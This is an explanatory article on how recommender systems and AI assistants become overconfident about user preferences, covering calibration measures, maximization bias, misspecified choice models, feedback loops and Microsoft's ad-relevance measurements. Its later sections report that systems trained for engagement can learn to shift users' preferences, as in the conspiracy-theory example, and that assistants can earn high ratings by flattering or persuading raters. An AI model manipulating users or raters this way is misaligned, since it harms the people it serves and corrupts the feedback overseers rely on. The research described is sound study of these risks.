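# Overconfidence about human preferences in deployed recommender and assistant systems: the evidence

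## How systems infer preferences, and what overconfidence means

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as clicks, ratings, statements or conversation. Recommender systems and AI assistants both depend on it. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements to show someone. An AI assistant, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, chooses what to write or do in response to a request. Neither has direct access to what the person wants, so developers train both on a proxy signal, which is something observable, like a click or a thumbs-up, that stands in for the preference.

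A system is overconfident about a person's preferences when it assigns its estimate a higher probability, or commits to it more firmly, than its accuracy justifies. Some AI safety proposals rely on the AI being uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, wait and accept correction. If the AI becomes confident while its estimates are still wrong, it loses that reason when people most need to correct it.

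### From past behaviour to a ranking

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that now ranks most of LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members. Software first gathers candidate posts from several sources. The model then takes in up to 1,000 posts from the member's recent history, each paired with a record of whether the member liked it, commented, lingered past a set time or did nothing. For each candidate post, it computes the probability that the member will take each action. The system ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, then applies some business rules to make final adjustments. During training, the model predicts each action in members' past records, and the training process corrects it where the record differs.

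Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called a first for a major social media platform. A predicted reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Under the 2023 weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.32, and a post with chances of 0.5% and 40% would score 0.27. If the reply weight fell to 5.0 and the like weight stayed the same, the scores would be 0.15 and 0.23, so the second post would rank higher even though the forecasts hadn't changed. Li and Gao describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement. Anyone with the logs can check the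 forecasts against what users did, but the logs can't establish whether a reply should count 27 times as much as a like.

Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger. The term describes the core of most feeds better than it describes the whole ranking system. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes an earlier observation that no real platform optimises for engagement alone, and gives an illustrative formula that adds ten points to an item certain to be shared and subtracts ten from one certain to be clickbait.

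In advertising, the size of a predicted probability matters as well as the order in which advertisements are ranked. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's advertising system multiplies the chance that a user clicks by the chance that a click leads to a purchase or other "conversion", then uses the product to rank the advertisement in an auction. A 2% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a conversion after it give a combined chance of one in a thousand. If the system mistakenly doubles the second figure, the advertisement looks twice as valuable as it is. *Confidence-Aware Multi-Field Model Calibration* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on work on Huawei's advertising platform, points out that such errors waste advertisers' money on ineffective ads.

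### From comparisons to an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model that continues text, and human feedback then steers it towards replies that people prefer. The AI company Anthropic gave an early account of the method in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. (In a separate exercise they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse.) A preference model learned from these choices to give any reply a score. The difference between two scores, Δ, converts into a probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring reply:

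P = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

If two replies have the same score, the preference model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring reply is about 73% if the scores differ by 1 and about 88% if they differ by 2. In the last stage, the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores. The assistant therefore learns to act on the preference model's estimate of what people want.

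How well a model predicts preferences depends on whose preferences they are. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Even a perfect model of the crowdworkers' choices would have been a mediocre predictor of the researchers' choices, and presumably of many later users' choices.

More evidence about preferences becomes available once an assistant is in use. Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in later rounds of training, which changes the assistant for everyone. A memory feature stores things a user has said, such as a diet, a job or a liking for short answers, and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. This affects only that user and requires no retraining. A stored note such as "is vegetarian" may not include a probability or an expiry date.

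### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, a paper from Microsoft's advertising group, write this as E[Y | S] = S, where S is the score and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The event should therefore happen in about 60% of the cases scored 0.6.

A set of 1,000 predictions, each made at 80%, is calibrated if about 800 come true and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 600 do. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, because the 95% interval around the observed 60% runs only from about 57% to 63%. Smaller samples have wider intervals. Zhao and colleagues describe an advertising slot with 50 clicks in 500 views, where the observed rate is 10% but the interval runs from 7.6% to 12.9%. Most of the categories they deal with have less data than that.

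Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses many such comparisons into one number. The analyst sorts predictions into groups of similar probability, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | observed frequency in group b − average prediction in group b |

The 1,000 predictions above form one group, with an ECE of 0.20. If we add another 1,000 predictions made at 30%, and 500 of them come true, these err by 20 points in the opposite direction, and the ECE stays at 0.20. But the average prediction across all 2,000 is 55%, and 55% of them (1,100) come true, so comparing only the totals would not reveal either error.

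Shen and colleagues found that Meta users who tapped an advertisement's call-to-action button converted at nearly four times the rate of users who only liked or commented on it. A single estimate for all clicks was too low for those who tapped the button and too high for the rest, even though the overall ratio of predicted to actual conversions looked good.

ECE can miss errors too, because it averages over whichever cases the analyst includes. In *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, Sato (2024) tested a recommender on a dataset of short videos and got an ECE of 0.001 over all items, which is close to perfect. Over the top-ranked items, the only ones a user would see, it was 0.070. Most items had predictions near zero, and they outweighed the few top-ranked items in the overall average. ECE also doesn't show the direction of an error. A system with an ECE of 0.20 may be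 overconfident, underconfident or, as in the example, both.

### Calibration is not ranking ability

A system can rank cases correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened scored higher than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability does not change it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that the same is true of any rescaling that strictly preserves order.

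Real data show this separation between ranking and calibration. On a public set of mobile advertising clicks, *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) reports an uncorrected model with an AUC of 0.7413 and an ECE of 0.0413. A standard correction that remaps the scores without reversing their order lowered the ECE to 0.0088 and left the AUC at 0.7413.

Some of this comes from how engineers train rankers. *MLPlatt* (2026) notes that common ranking objectives ignore any change to the scores that preserves their order, so the raw scores are not probabilities. Training data can have a similar effect. LinkedIn keeps every post that drew a click but only a random tenth of those that did not. Suppose, for illustration, that the true click rate were 5%. Of 1,000 posts, 50 would have clicks and 950 would not. Keeping a tenth of the 950 leaves 95, which raises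 the apparent click rate to 34%. A model trained on such data will overstate every probability unless someone corrects for the missing posts, though its ranking may barely suffer. Hertel and colleagues compare model designs by AUC, which is a reasonable choice for a feed but does not measure calibration.

A system can also be calibrated without having learned anything about individual preferences. For example, if viewers finish half of all videos, a system that predicts 50% for every viewer and every video is calibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) analyses this kind of predictor. The predictor's measured ECE shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, and in a finite sample it can get a lower ECE than a forecaster who reports the true probability each time. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred any particular person's preferences.

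### Three things a system might be predicting

All these measures compare a prediction with an outcome, and somebody has to choose which outcome to use. For preferences, the main candidates are what the person will do, what they approve of at the moment, and what they endorse on reflection. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked.

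Clicks, replies and viewing time record what people do, so a platform that wants to know whether they approve in the moment has to ask. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in a random sample of Facebook viewing sessions, that asks how well the short video just watched matches the viewer's interests on a scale of 1 to 5. The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3% against these answers, meaning that viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches the rules declared. Meta then trained a model on the answers to estimate the probability that a user is satisfied, and precision rose to 63.2%. These figures show how often a declared match was right, but they don't measure calibration or show how confident the estimates were.

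The crowdworkers' comparisons used to train an assistant also record approval in the moment, and the crowdworkers are usually not the people the assistant will later serve. By contrast, the advertising scores that Somani and colleagues study predict whether an advertisement is relevant to a search under a written rubric, regardless of whether anyone clicks on it.

Endorsement on reflection is the hardest to observe. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) starts from the fact that "people can choose things they don't want" and models a user as two selves, one impulsive and one with longer-run aims. It counts the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a philosophical choice more than a finding, and it is open to dispute because people asked for their considered view may describe the person they would like to be. But even someone who doubts the value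 of reflection should accept that the two selves can want different things, and that you can't tell from a click which one chose.

A user may reliably click on posts she wishes she had not seen. If her feed includes 100 furious arguments between strangers over a month, each with a predicted 70% chance of a click, and she clicks on 70, the predictions are perfectly calibrated as forecasts of behaviour. But if she later reviews all 100 and is glad to have seen only ten, 70% was 60 points too high as the chance that she would endorse seeing a post. Another month of click data would improve the click forecast without reducing this error, and no audit against clicks would detect it. The click model predicted only clicks. The overconfidence lies in the platform's weights, which treat a probable click as a sign that the post is worth showing her. A definition of overconfidence therefore has to cover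 commitments as well as probabilities.

The case is invented, but there are signs that something similar happens at scale. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and found that the platform's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. People's general values don't fully determine which posts they would endorse, so this is only indirect evidence about endorsement.

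### Reading confidence from a system that does not state it

Feeds do not announce how sure they are, and assistants often do not either. An outsider has to infer it.

The most direct evidence of a system's confidence is its internal probabilities, for anyone who can access them. Bai and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by their preference models with crowdworkers' actual choices. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. In the same paper, however, this good calibration did not carry over to unfamiliar material. On a question about how US presidential elections work, the preference models strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle errors over a reply that admitted ignorance. The fluent reply was written by humans, whereas the training data came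 from models.

A system can also base its confidence on whether several preference models agree. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained an assistant to score well on only one of them. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. When two such models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a careful system would lower its confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and can share their mistakes.

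Overconfidence can also be inferred from whether a system acts or asks. Deference, meaning that an AI leaves a decision to a human by asking, waiting or accepting correction, is rational below a certain level of confidence. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss L, a question causes a loss c, and the system assigns probability p to having understood the user. Acting at once is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × L is less than c, or equivalently if p is greater than 1 − c/L. If a wrong hotel booking is fifty times as bad as a moment's interruption, the threshold is 98%. An assistant that books without asking is acting as if p were at least that high, whatever its internal estimate, and if its guesses are right 80% of the time, its conduct is overconfident. This inference depends on the losses one assumes. It also requires that the system could have asked, and a feed that must fill a screen in a fraction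 of a second usually has no opportunity to ask the user anything.

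## Why a preference estimate can grow certain and wrong

Theoretical work gives four reasons why a system that gathers more data about people may stay wrong about them, or grow confident faster than its mistakes shrink. A system that picks the option it scores highest tends to pick one it has overestimated. If it has a wrong model of how people choose, each new click can make it more confident in a false conclusion. It learns nothing more about things it has stopped showing. And if its actions change what people want, its predictions can come true because it acted on them. More data or deliberate experiments remove some of these errors but not others.

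### The top score tends to be too high

Suppose a recommender has 100 videos to choose from, and a user has exactly a 5% chance of clicking on any of them. The system's estimate of each click rate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is about the precision that 475 past showings of each video would give. But the system shows the video with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages about 7.5%, because the largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The user still clicks 5% of the time, so the prediction the system acts on is on average about 50% too high.

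A longer list of candidates makes this worse, because at least one estimate is more likely to be far too high by chance. The top estimate would average 6.5% with 10 videos and 8.2% with 1,000. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An error shared by all the videos would shift every estimate together, so choosing the highest would inflate it less.

The example is also extreme because the videos all have the same true click rate. If their true rates varied around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the top estimate would average about 8.5%, and that video's true rate would average about 6.8%. Picking the top video would then be worthwhile, but its score would still be about 1.8 points too high.

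Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, call this maximization bias and study it in advertising. In their example, two advertisements each have a true click rate of 0.5, but the higher of the two predicted rates averages 0.55. Errors that put each prediction at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance would produce that figure, since at least one would be 0.6 three times out of four. They attribute the bias to measuring calibration on advertisements that the model itself selected, and find that it gets worse when live cases differ from the training data. This is plausible because a model usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar material, and selection favours large overestimates.

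An unbiased estimate can still be miscalibrated. In the example where every video has a click rate of 5%, videos scored at 7% and videos scored at 3% both get clicks 5% of the time, so the scores fail the test E[Y | S] = S. A system can fix this by pulling its scores towards the average according to how noisy they are. When the true rates vary as much as the errors do, the right correction halves each score's distance from 5%, which turns the top score of 8.5% into the correct 6.8%. Fan, Si and Zhang propose a correction that also depends on the estimated variance. They tested it on a neural-network recommender with a large real-world dataset and report that it reduced the bias without harming the ranking.

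More data also helps, but slowly. Four times as many showings would halve the error and bring the top estimate in the first example down from 7.5% to about 6.25%. In a catalogue that keeps gaining items, the newest always have little data, so the error never falls this far for every item. The poor calibration that Sato found among top-ranked videos fits this pattern, although selection may not be the only cause.

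### A wrong assumption can turn data into false certainty

Random errors average out as data accumulate, but errors in the system's assumptions about how people choose do not.

Suppose a system is trying to learn which of two shows, A and B, a user prefers. It starts with even odds and assumes that people click on the show they prefer 70% of the time. This user values B more, but A has a more eye-catching picture, and she clicks on A 60% of the time. Each click on A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each click on B divides them by the same amount. After 100 choices, with 60 clicks on A and 40 on B, the odds in favour of A are:

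(0.7 / 0.3)^(60 − 40) ≈ 23 million to 1

After ten choices, the odds in favor of the false conclusion would be about 5 to 1, which would still leave some reason to ask her. After a thousand, they would be about 10^73 to 1.

The click record does show a problem, because the system forecast that 70% of clicks would go to A and only 60% did. But if an engineer notices this and changes the assumption to 60%, the forecasts match the clicks perfectly, and comparing the two no longer reveals an error. The odds after 100 choices fall to about 3,300 to 1, but they still favour the wrong show.

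The 70% rule is a simple case of Boltzmann rationality, a standard assumption that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value). A higher β means less noisy choices. The formula that converts an assistant's preference-model scores into probabilities has the same form, and gives 70% when two replies' scores differ by about 0.85. Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals, written as a "reward function", from their behavior.

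A wrong choice rule can still lead to the right conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, given unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption identifies the best action if, and in general only if, the person takes that action more often than any other. If the user had clicked on B 55% of the time, the 70% assumption would still have been wrong, but after 100 choices the system would have favoured B by about 4,800 to 1 and been right. The eye-catching picture misleads the system because it makes her choose the worse option more often than the better one. If the system must instead learn how a person would rank every possible course of action, Skalse and Abate show that the assumption can be wrong only about β.

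A system can learn the wrong preferences from a choice if it misjudges which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she values flashy packaging. In their most extreme case, the person's choice is, by her true preferences, the worst of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot moves strongly towards the opposite preferences. Other mistakes about the available options do much less harm.

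Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by irrational behaviour with that done by misunderstanding it. In simulated tasks, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than switching from one kind of irrationality to another did when the system had the right model. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went for a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. A system that assumed she had seen both would infer that the nearby reward was nearly as good.

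#### Learning the choice rule from the same data

A system that tries to learn how people choose, instead of assuming it, cannot do so from behaviour alone, even if it already predicts every action perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using two parts, a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Someone who always clicks on A may want A and choose well, may dislike A and always choose what she dislikes most, or may not care and click on A from habit.

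Scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third, even though both sound absurd. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation with the opposite preferences and almost the same complexity. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Part of the argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. But it seems hard to avoid the conclusion that a system needs some assumption about human rationality that it can't get from observing behaviour.

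This result does not by itself imply overconfidence, because a system that kept all the explanations open would stay uncertain however much it observed. The system becomes certain when it assumes one planner, and whether its estimate is correct then depends on whether that planner is the right one.

#### Whether small errors matter

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in problems where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. However, their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model on exactly the actions in the dataset, and they think this is unlikely in practice.

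The good answer is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between assumed and actual behaviour

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit. The result assumes strong log-concavity, and the constant c measures how strongly that condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to switch. Hong and colleagues show that it can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

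Researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. A system that assumed near-perfect play made errors in inferring where they were trying to land. These errors fell as the researchers moved the system's assumptions closer to how the players actually played.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object to how it measures error, because two reward functions that contain only small numbers can be numerically very close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. They use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions give the same ranking. With it, they prove that an arbitrarily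 small mistake about, for example, how much a person discounts the future can lead the standard models to infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

These worst-case results cover every reward function a person could conceivably have, and Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set of candidates might restore some guarantees. The results are consistent with the Lunar Lander experiment, where a better model of the players did give better inferences, but they mean that this improvement can't be guaranteed in general. Even the optimistic result offers little comfort about the user who clicks on the eye-catching picture, because the system's error about her is not small. It expects someone who prefers B to click on B 70% of the time, and she does so 40% of the time.

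Better-chosen data could help her, though. Suppose the system assigned the eye-catching picture to A or B at random, and she clicked on B 80% of the time when B had it and 40% of the time when A had it. Over 100 choices she would click on B about 60 times, and the same flawed calculation would give odds of 23 million to 1 in favour of B. But somebody would first have to suspect that the picture was causing the error. Randomly varying the order of the shows, or the time of day, would not correct it.

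### What the system never shows, it never corrects

A recommender's choices also affect which data it collects. Suppose item A has a well-established click rate of 5%, and a new item, B, has a true rate of 8%. The system shows B 20 times as a trial, then always shows whichever item has the higher observed rate. The chance that B gets no clicks in its trial is 0.92^20, or about 19%. If that happens, the system records a rate of 0% for B and never shows it again. A million more visits will make the estimate for A very precise, but the estimate for B will stay at 0% because the system collects no more data on it.

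The system would look accurate in the logs, because it predicts that users will click on A 5% of the time, and they do. But it gets three fewer clicks per hundred showings than it could, and this loss doesn't appear in the data.

If B had by chance got three clicks in its trial, the system would have overestimated its rate at 15%, shown it more often and soon lowered the estimate. The feedback loop therefore corrects some of the overestimates that selection favours, but underestimates can last indefinitely.

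*On Calibrated Predictions* (2012) studies the same dependence in search advertising, where predictions partly determine which events occur. A predicted click rate helps determine which advertisement appears, and the prediction can be tested only if its advertisement appears. Fan, Si and Zhang likewise point out that the training data cover only advertisements a system has already shown.

The system was overconfident in treating B's click rate as settled at 0% after twenty showings without a click, since even an item with a true rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of that result. If the system had kept giving B 1% of the traffic, then over the next 100,000 visits B would have had 1,000 showings and about 80 clicks, enough to show fairly clearly that it was better than A. If B had really been worse, with a rate of 2%, the experiment would have lost about 30 clicks out of 5,000. Without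 this kind of exploration, no amount of extra data would fix the problem.

#### When interest changes with exposure

The cure assumes that the user's interests stay fixed while the system learns about them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate a user whose interests change in response to what she is shown. She has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). Clicking raises her interest by a small step, δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. If μ is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.46δ each time she sees the item. If μ is −1, it falls by the same average amount. Near zero, it is about equally likely to rise or fall, but chance eventually pushes it to one side, and it then tends to keep moving in that direction.

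Jiang and colleagues prove that if a system keeps showing a user an item indefinitely, her interest in it will grow or fall without limit under fairly mild conditions. The change in interest at each step must be bounded, and the average change must stay above some fixed size, upward when interest is high and downward when it is low. These conditions won't hold for everyone. A user who tires of items she sees too often would tend to return to a moderate level of interest, and in a simpler version of their model her interest settles down.

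They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing 5 items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. The recommender given exact information about the user's current interests drove those interests to extremes faster than the two that had to learn them by trial and error. Only the recommender given advance information about which items' appeal would grow fastest was quicker. A random recommender was the slowest, but the user's interests still drifted.

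So accuracy did not protect the user from drift. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the drift, because the extra exploration turned up items whose appeal grew faster, but adding more noise slowed it. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under the random recommender and the two that learned by trial and error, but not under the two with perfect information. These results come from simulated users whose interests follow a rule that the researchers chose, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

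### Acting on a prediction can make it true

A system that can change what people want can also make its own predictions come true. Suppose 30% of a group of users would come to like true-crime videos by the summer if left to themselves. The system predicts 70%, fills the feeds of 1,000 of them with true crime, and by the summer 700 like it. By the usual test, the prediction is perfectly calibrated. If the platform had withheld the extra videos from another 1,000 users, chosen at random, about 300 of them would have come to like the genre. The 70% was a correct forecast of what would happen under these recommendations, but only the comparison group shows that it was 40 points too high as an estimate of where the users' own tastes were heading.

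Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained to raise long-term engagement have an incentive to shift users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. Moving users towards those preferences raises engagement, and systems can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

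One proposal is for designers to estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. A model trained on past logs predicts the preferences users would have under the new system, and the designers compare these with preferences they consider safe, such as those users would have under random recommendations. For each item a user picks, the designers subtract its value under the safe preferences from its value under the predicted ones. A large total means that users are enjoying things they would not otherwise have wanted.

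In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. One that considered only the next click had the same effect, but a weaker one. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse on their measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The method has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to clicks, so it is also vulnerable to misspecification. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting of this kind occurs in practice.

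#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A later analysis, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reduces the incentive to a simple example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps is worth:

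−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive whenever H is more than 2, so a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for preferences that can change once but not change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

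Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it does have an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. Only a system that plans further ahead would account for that loss of trust.

New data don't solve this problem either. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, a survey or retraining will confirm that he wants conspiracy theories. The system's estimate of his current preferences is then correct, and even complete confidence in it would pass any test of accuracy. The system's mistake, if it made one, was to treat the preferences he would end up with as the ones it should serve. Randomized experiments can establish that the system changed him, but not whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could describe influence that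 most people would welcome. Education and therapy, for example, are meant to change people.

Assistants can also influence the judgements used to score them. People compare an assistant's replies after reading them, so a reply can score highly because it flattered or persuaded them. Relying on a person's original preferences instead would avoid rewarding that influence, but if someone started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep them one even if they later began to change their mind.

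Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each rule either allows influence that people might well object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule requires the AI to leave the person at least as well off as if it had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences he might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

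## Measured confidence in production recommenders and advertising systems

Companies that run recommenders and advertising auctions record both their predictions and the outcomes, so they can measure whether the predictions were too high or too low. Their published results include errors in both directions. The clearest overestimates appear where a filter has already selected the cases, and where a user has little history with the kind of item offered. On one large shopping platform, the ranking model underestimated clicks on items of every age. Engineers usually publish such figures alongside a method for fixing the problem, so the published cases are probably worse than average.

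### A relevance score on its way to an auction

The most detailed measurement comes from Microsoft's search advertising. When someone searches, a model gives each candidate ad a score, which is its estimated probability of being relevant to the search. Filters then remove some candidates, and an auction uses the scores to reject weak ads and rank the rest. Somani and colleagues compared the scores at three stages with labels that mark each ad as relevant or defective. Because these labels do not depend on clicks, the comparison could include ads that never reached a user.

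The test ran for 20 days in two regions, on 5% of search requests. At each stage, Somani and colleagues sampled 25,000 candidates per region and sorted them by score into 50 equal groups. The table gives the ECE in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The "recalibrated" columns cover searches where they corrected the scores just before the auction.

| Stage | Region 1, original | Region 1, recalibrated | Region 2, original | Region 2, recalibrated |
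|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 156 | – | 185 | – |
| Before the auction | 784 | 314 | 809 | 234 |
| Ads shown to users | 633 | 233 | 711 | 143 |

In the original system, the average error rose from under 2 percentage points at the model's output to about 8 at the auction, although the model had not changed. Nearly all of the later error was overconfidence. Scores entering the auction were on average 7.3 points too high in one region and 7.8 in the other, which could not be so close to the average error if many groups had scores that were too low. Among the highest-scoring ads, the share that was relevant was 6 to 24 points lower than the score.

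Sampling noise probably explains much of the error at the model's output. Each group held about 500 ads. If the true share of relevant ads is 80%, the share in a group that size will differ from it by about 1.4 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of around 140 basis points. The true error may therefore have risen by more than the fourfold to fivefold that Somani and colleagues report.

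#### Three sources of error

To find the cause, Somani and colleagues split the average error after filtering into three parts. They define the error as the outcome minus the score, so a negative error means that the score was too high. Let p_b be group b's share of the ads before filtering and r_b its average error, and let p′_b and r′_b be the same quantities after filtering. The three parts are:

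Inherited error: E = Σ p_b × r_b

Composition shift: C = Σ (p′_b − p_b) × r_b

Residual shift: W = Σ p′_b × (r′_b − r_b)

Inherited error is the average error before filtering. Composition shift occurs when the filter changes the mix of scores. Suppose ads scored at 0.9 are relevant 85% of the time, ads scored at 0.5 are relevant 55% of the time, and there are equal numbers of each. The errors of −5 and +5 points cancel. If the filter keeps three high-scoring ads for every low-scoring one, the average error becomes −2.5 points, even though neither group's error has changed.

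Residual shift arises when, among ads with the same score, the ones the filter keeps are unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 ads score 0.80 and 800 of them are relevant, so the score is accurate. The filter passes 200 of these ads, which still score 0.80, but only 145 of them (72.5%) are relevant.

Almost all of Microsoft's error came from residual shift. In the first region, residual shift contributed −7.5 points, compared with +0.1 from inherited error and +0.2 from composition shift. In the second, the figures were −7.0, −0.8 and −0.1. Among ads with similar scores, the filters were keeping the less relevant ones. Somani and colleagues do not identify which filtering rule did this. It may have been a rule that favours high bids, if advertisers with less relevant ads tend to bid more.

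If the score was calibrated, a filter that used only the score could not have had this effect, because it would have treated all ads scored at 0.80 alike. Keeping only the top-scoring ads, for example, would have left the score calibrated. The maximization bias described earlier affects noisy scores that are not calibrated to begin with. A calibrated score can lose its calibration when the filter uses information that helps predict relevance and that the score does not already reflect.

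#### Correcting the score where the auction uses it

The model was already well calibrated at its output, so retraining it to improve calibration there would not have helped. Somani and colleagues instead took about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived filtering in an earlier week and fitted a curve that converts each score into the share of relevant ads at that score. Applying this curve just before the auction cut the ECE at that point by 60% and 71%, and among the ads shown to users by 63% and 80%. They did not change the model, the filters or the auction rules.

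The correction also reduced the number of ads people saw. The auction rejects ads below a quality threshold, and the inflated scores had been letting defective ads through. With corrected scores, ad coverage fell by 3.1% in one region and 9.2% in the other. Click rates rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and people returned quickly to the search results after a click 1.2% and 2.4% less often. Revenue did not change measurably, so correcting the overconfidence cost the company little or nothing in the short run. Engineers need to refit the curve periodically because the correction itself, like new filters and models, changes which ads get through.

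#### A replay on public data

Somani and colleagues expect the same problem in any system that scores items in one stage and filters them in another. They tested this outside Microsoft on two public datasets, KuaiRand (short-video viewing) and Criteo (online advertising). They trained and calibrated a model to predict clicks, then simulated a filter that kept 10% of cases according to a second model's predictions. The second model predicted long views in the video data and conversions, such as purchases, in the advertising data.

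When the click model and the filter had the same information, filtering shifted the average error by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The effect was larger in the advertising data when the click model lacked some information that the filter could use, such as users' histories. Click predictions were then 6.8 points too low when the filter favoured likely conversions and 7.7 points too high when it favoured unlikely ones. Refitting the scores on the cases that passed the filter reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 90% and 93%. In the video data, withholding information from the click model had little effect, with shifts of 0.9 and 0.4 points.

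The replay supports the explanation but not the idea that filtering always causes overconfidence. Filtering can make scores too low as easily as too high, and how much it matters depends on the information available to the filter.

### Errors that cancel in the average

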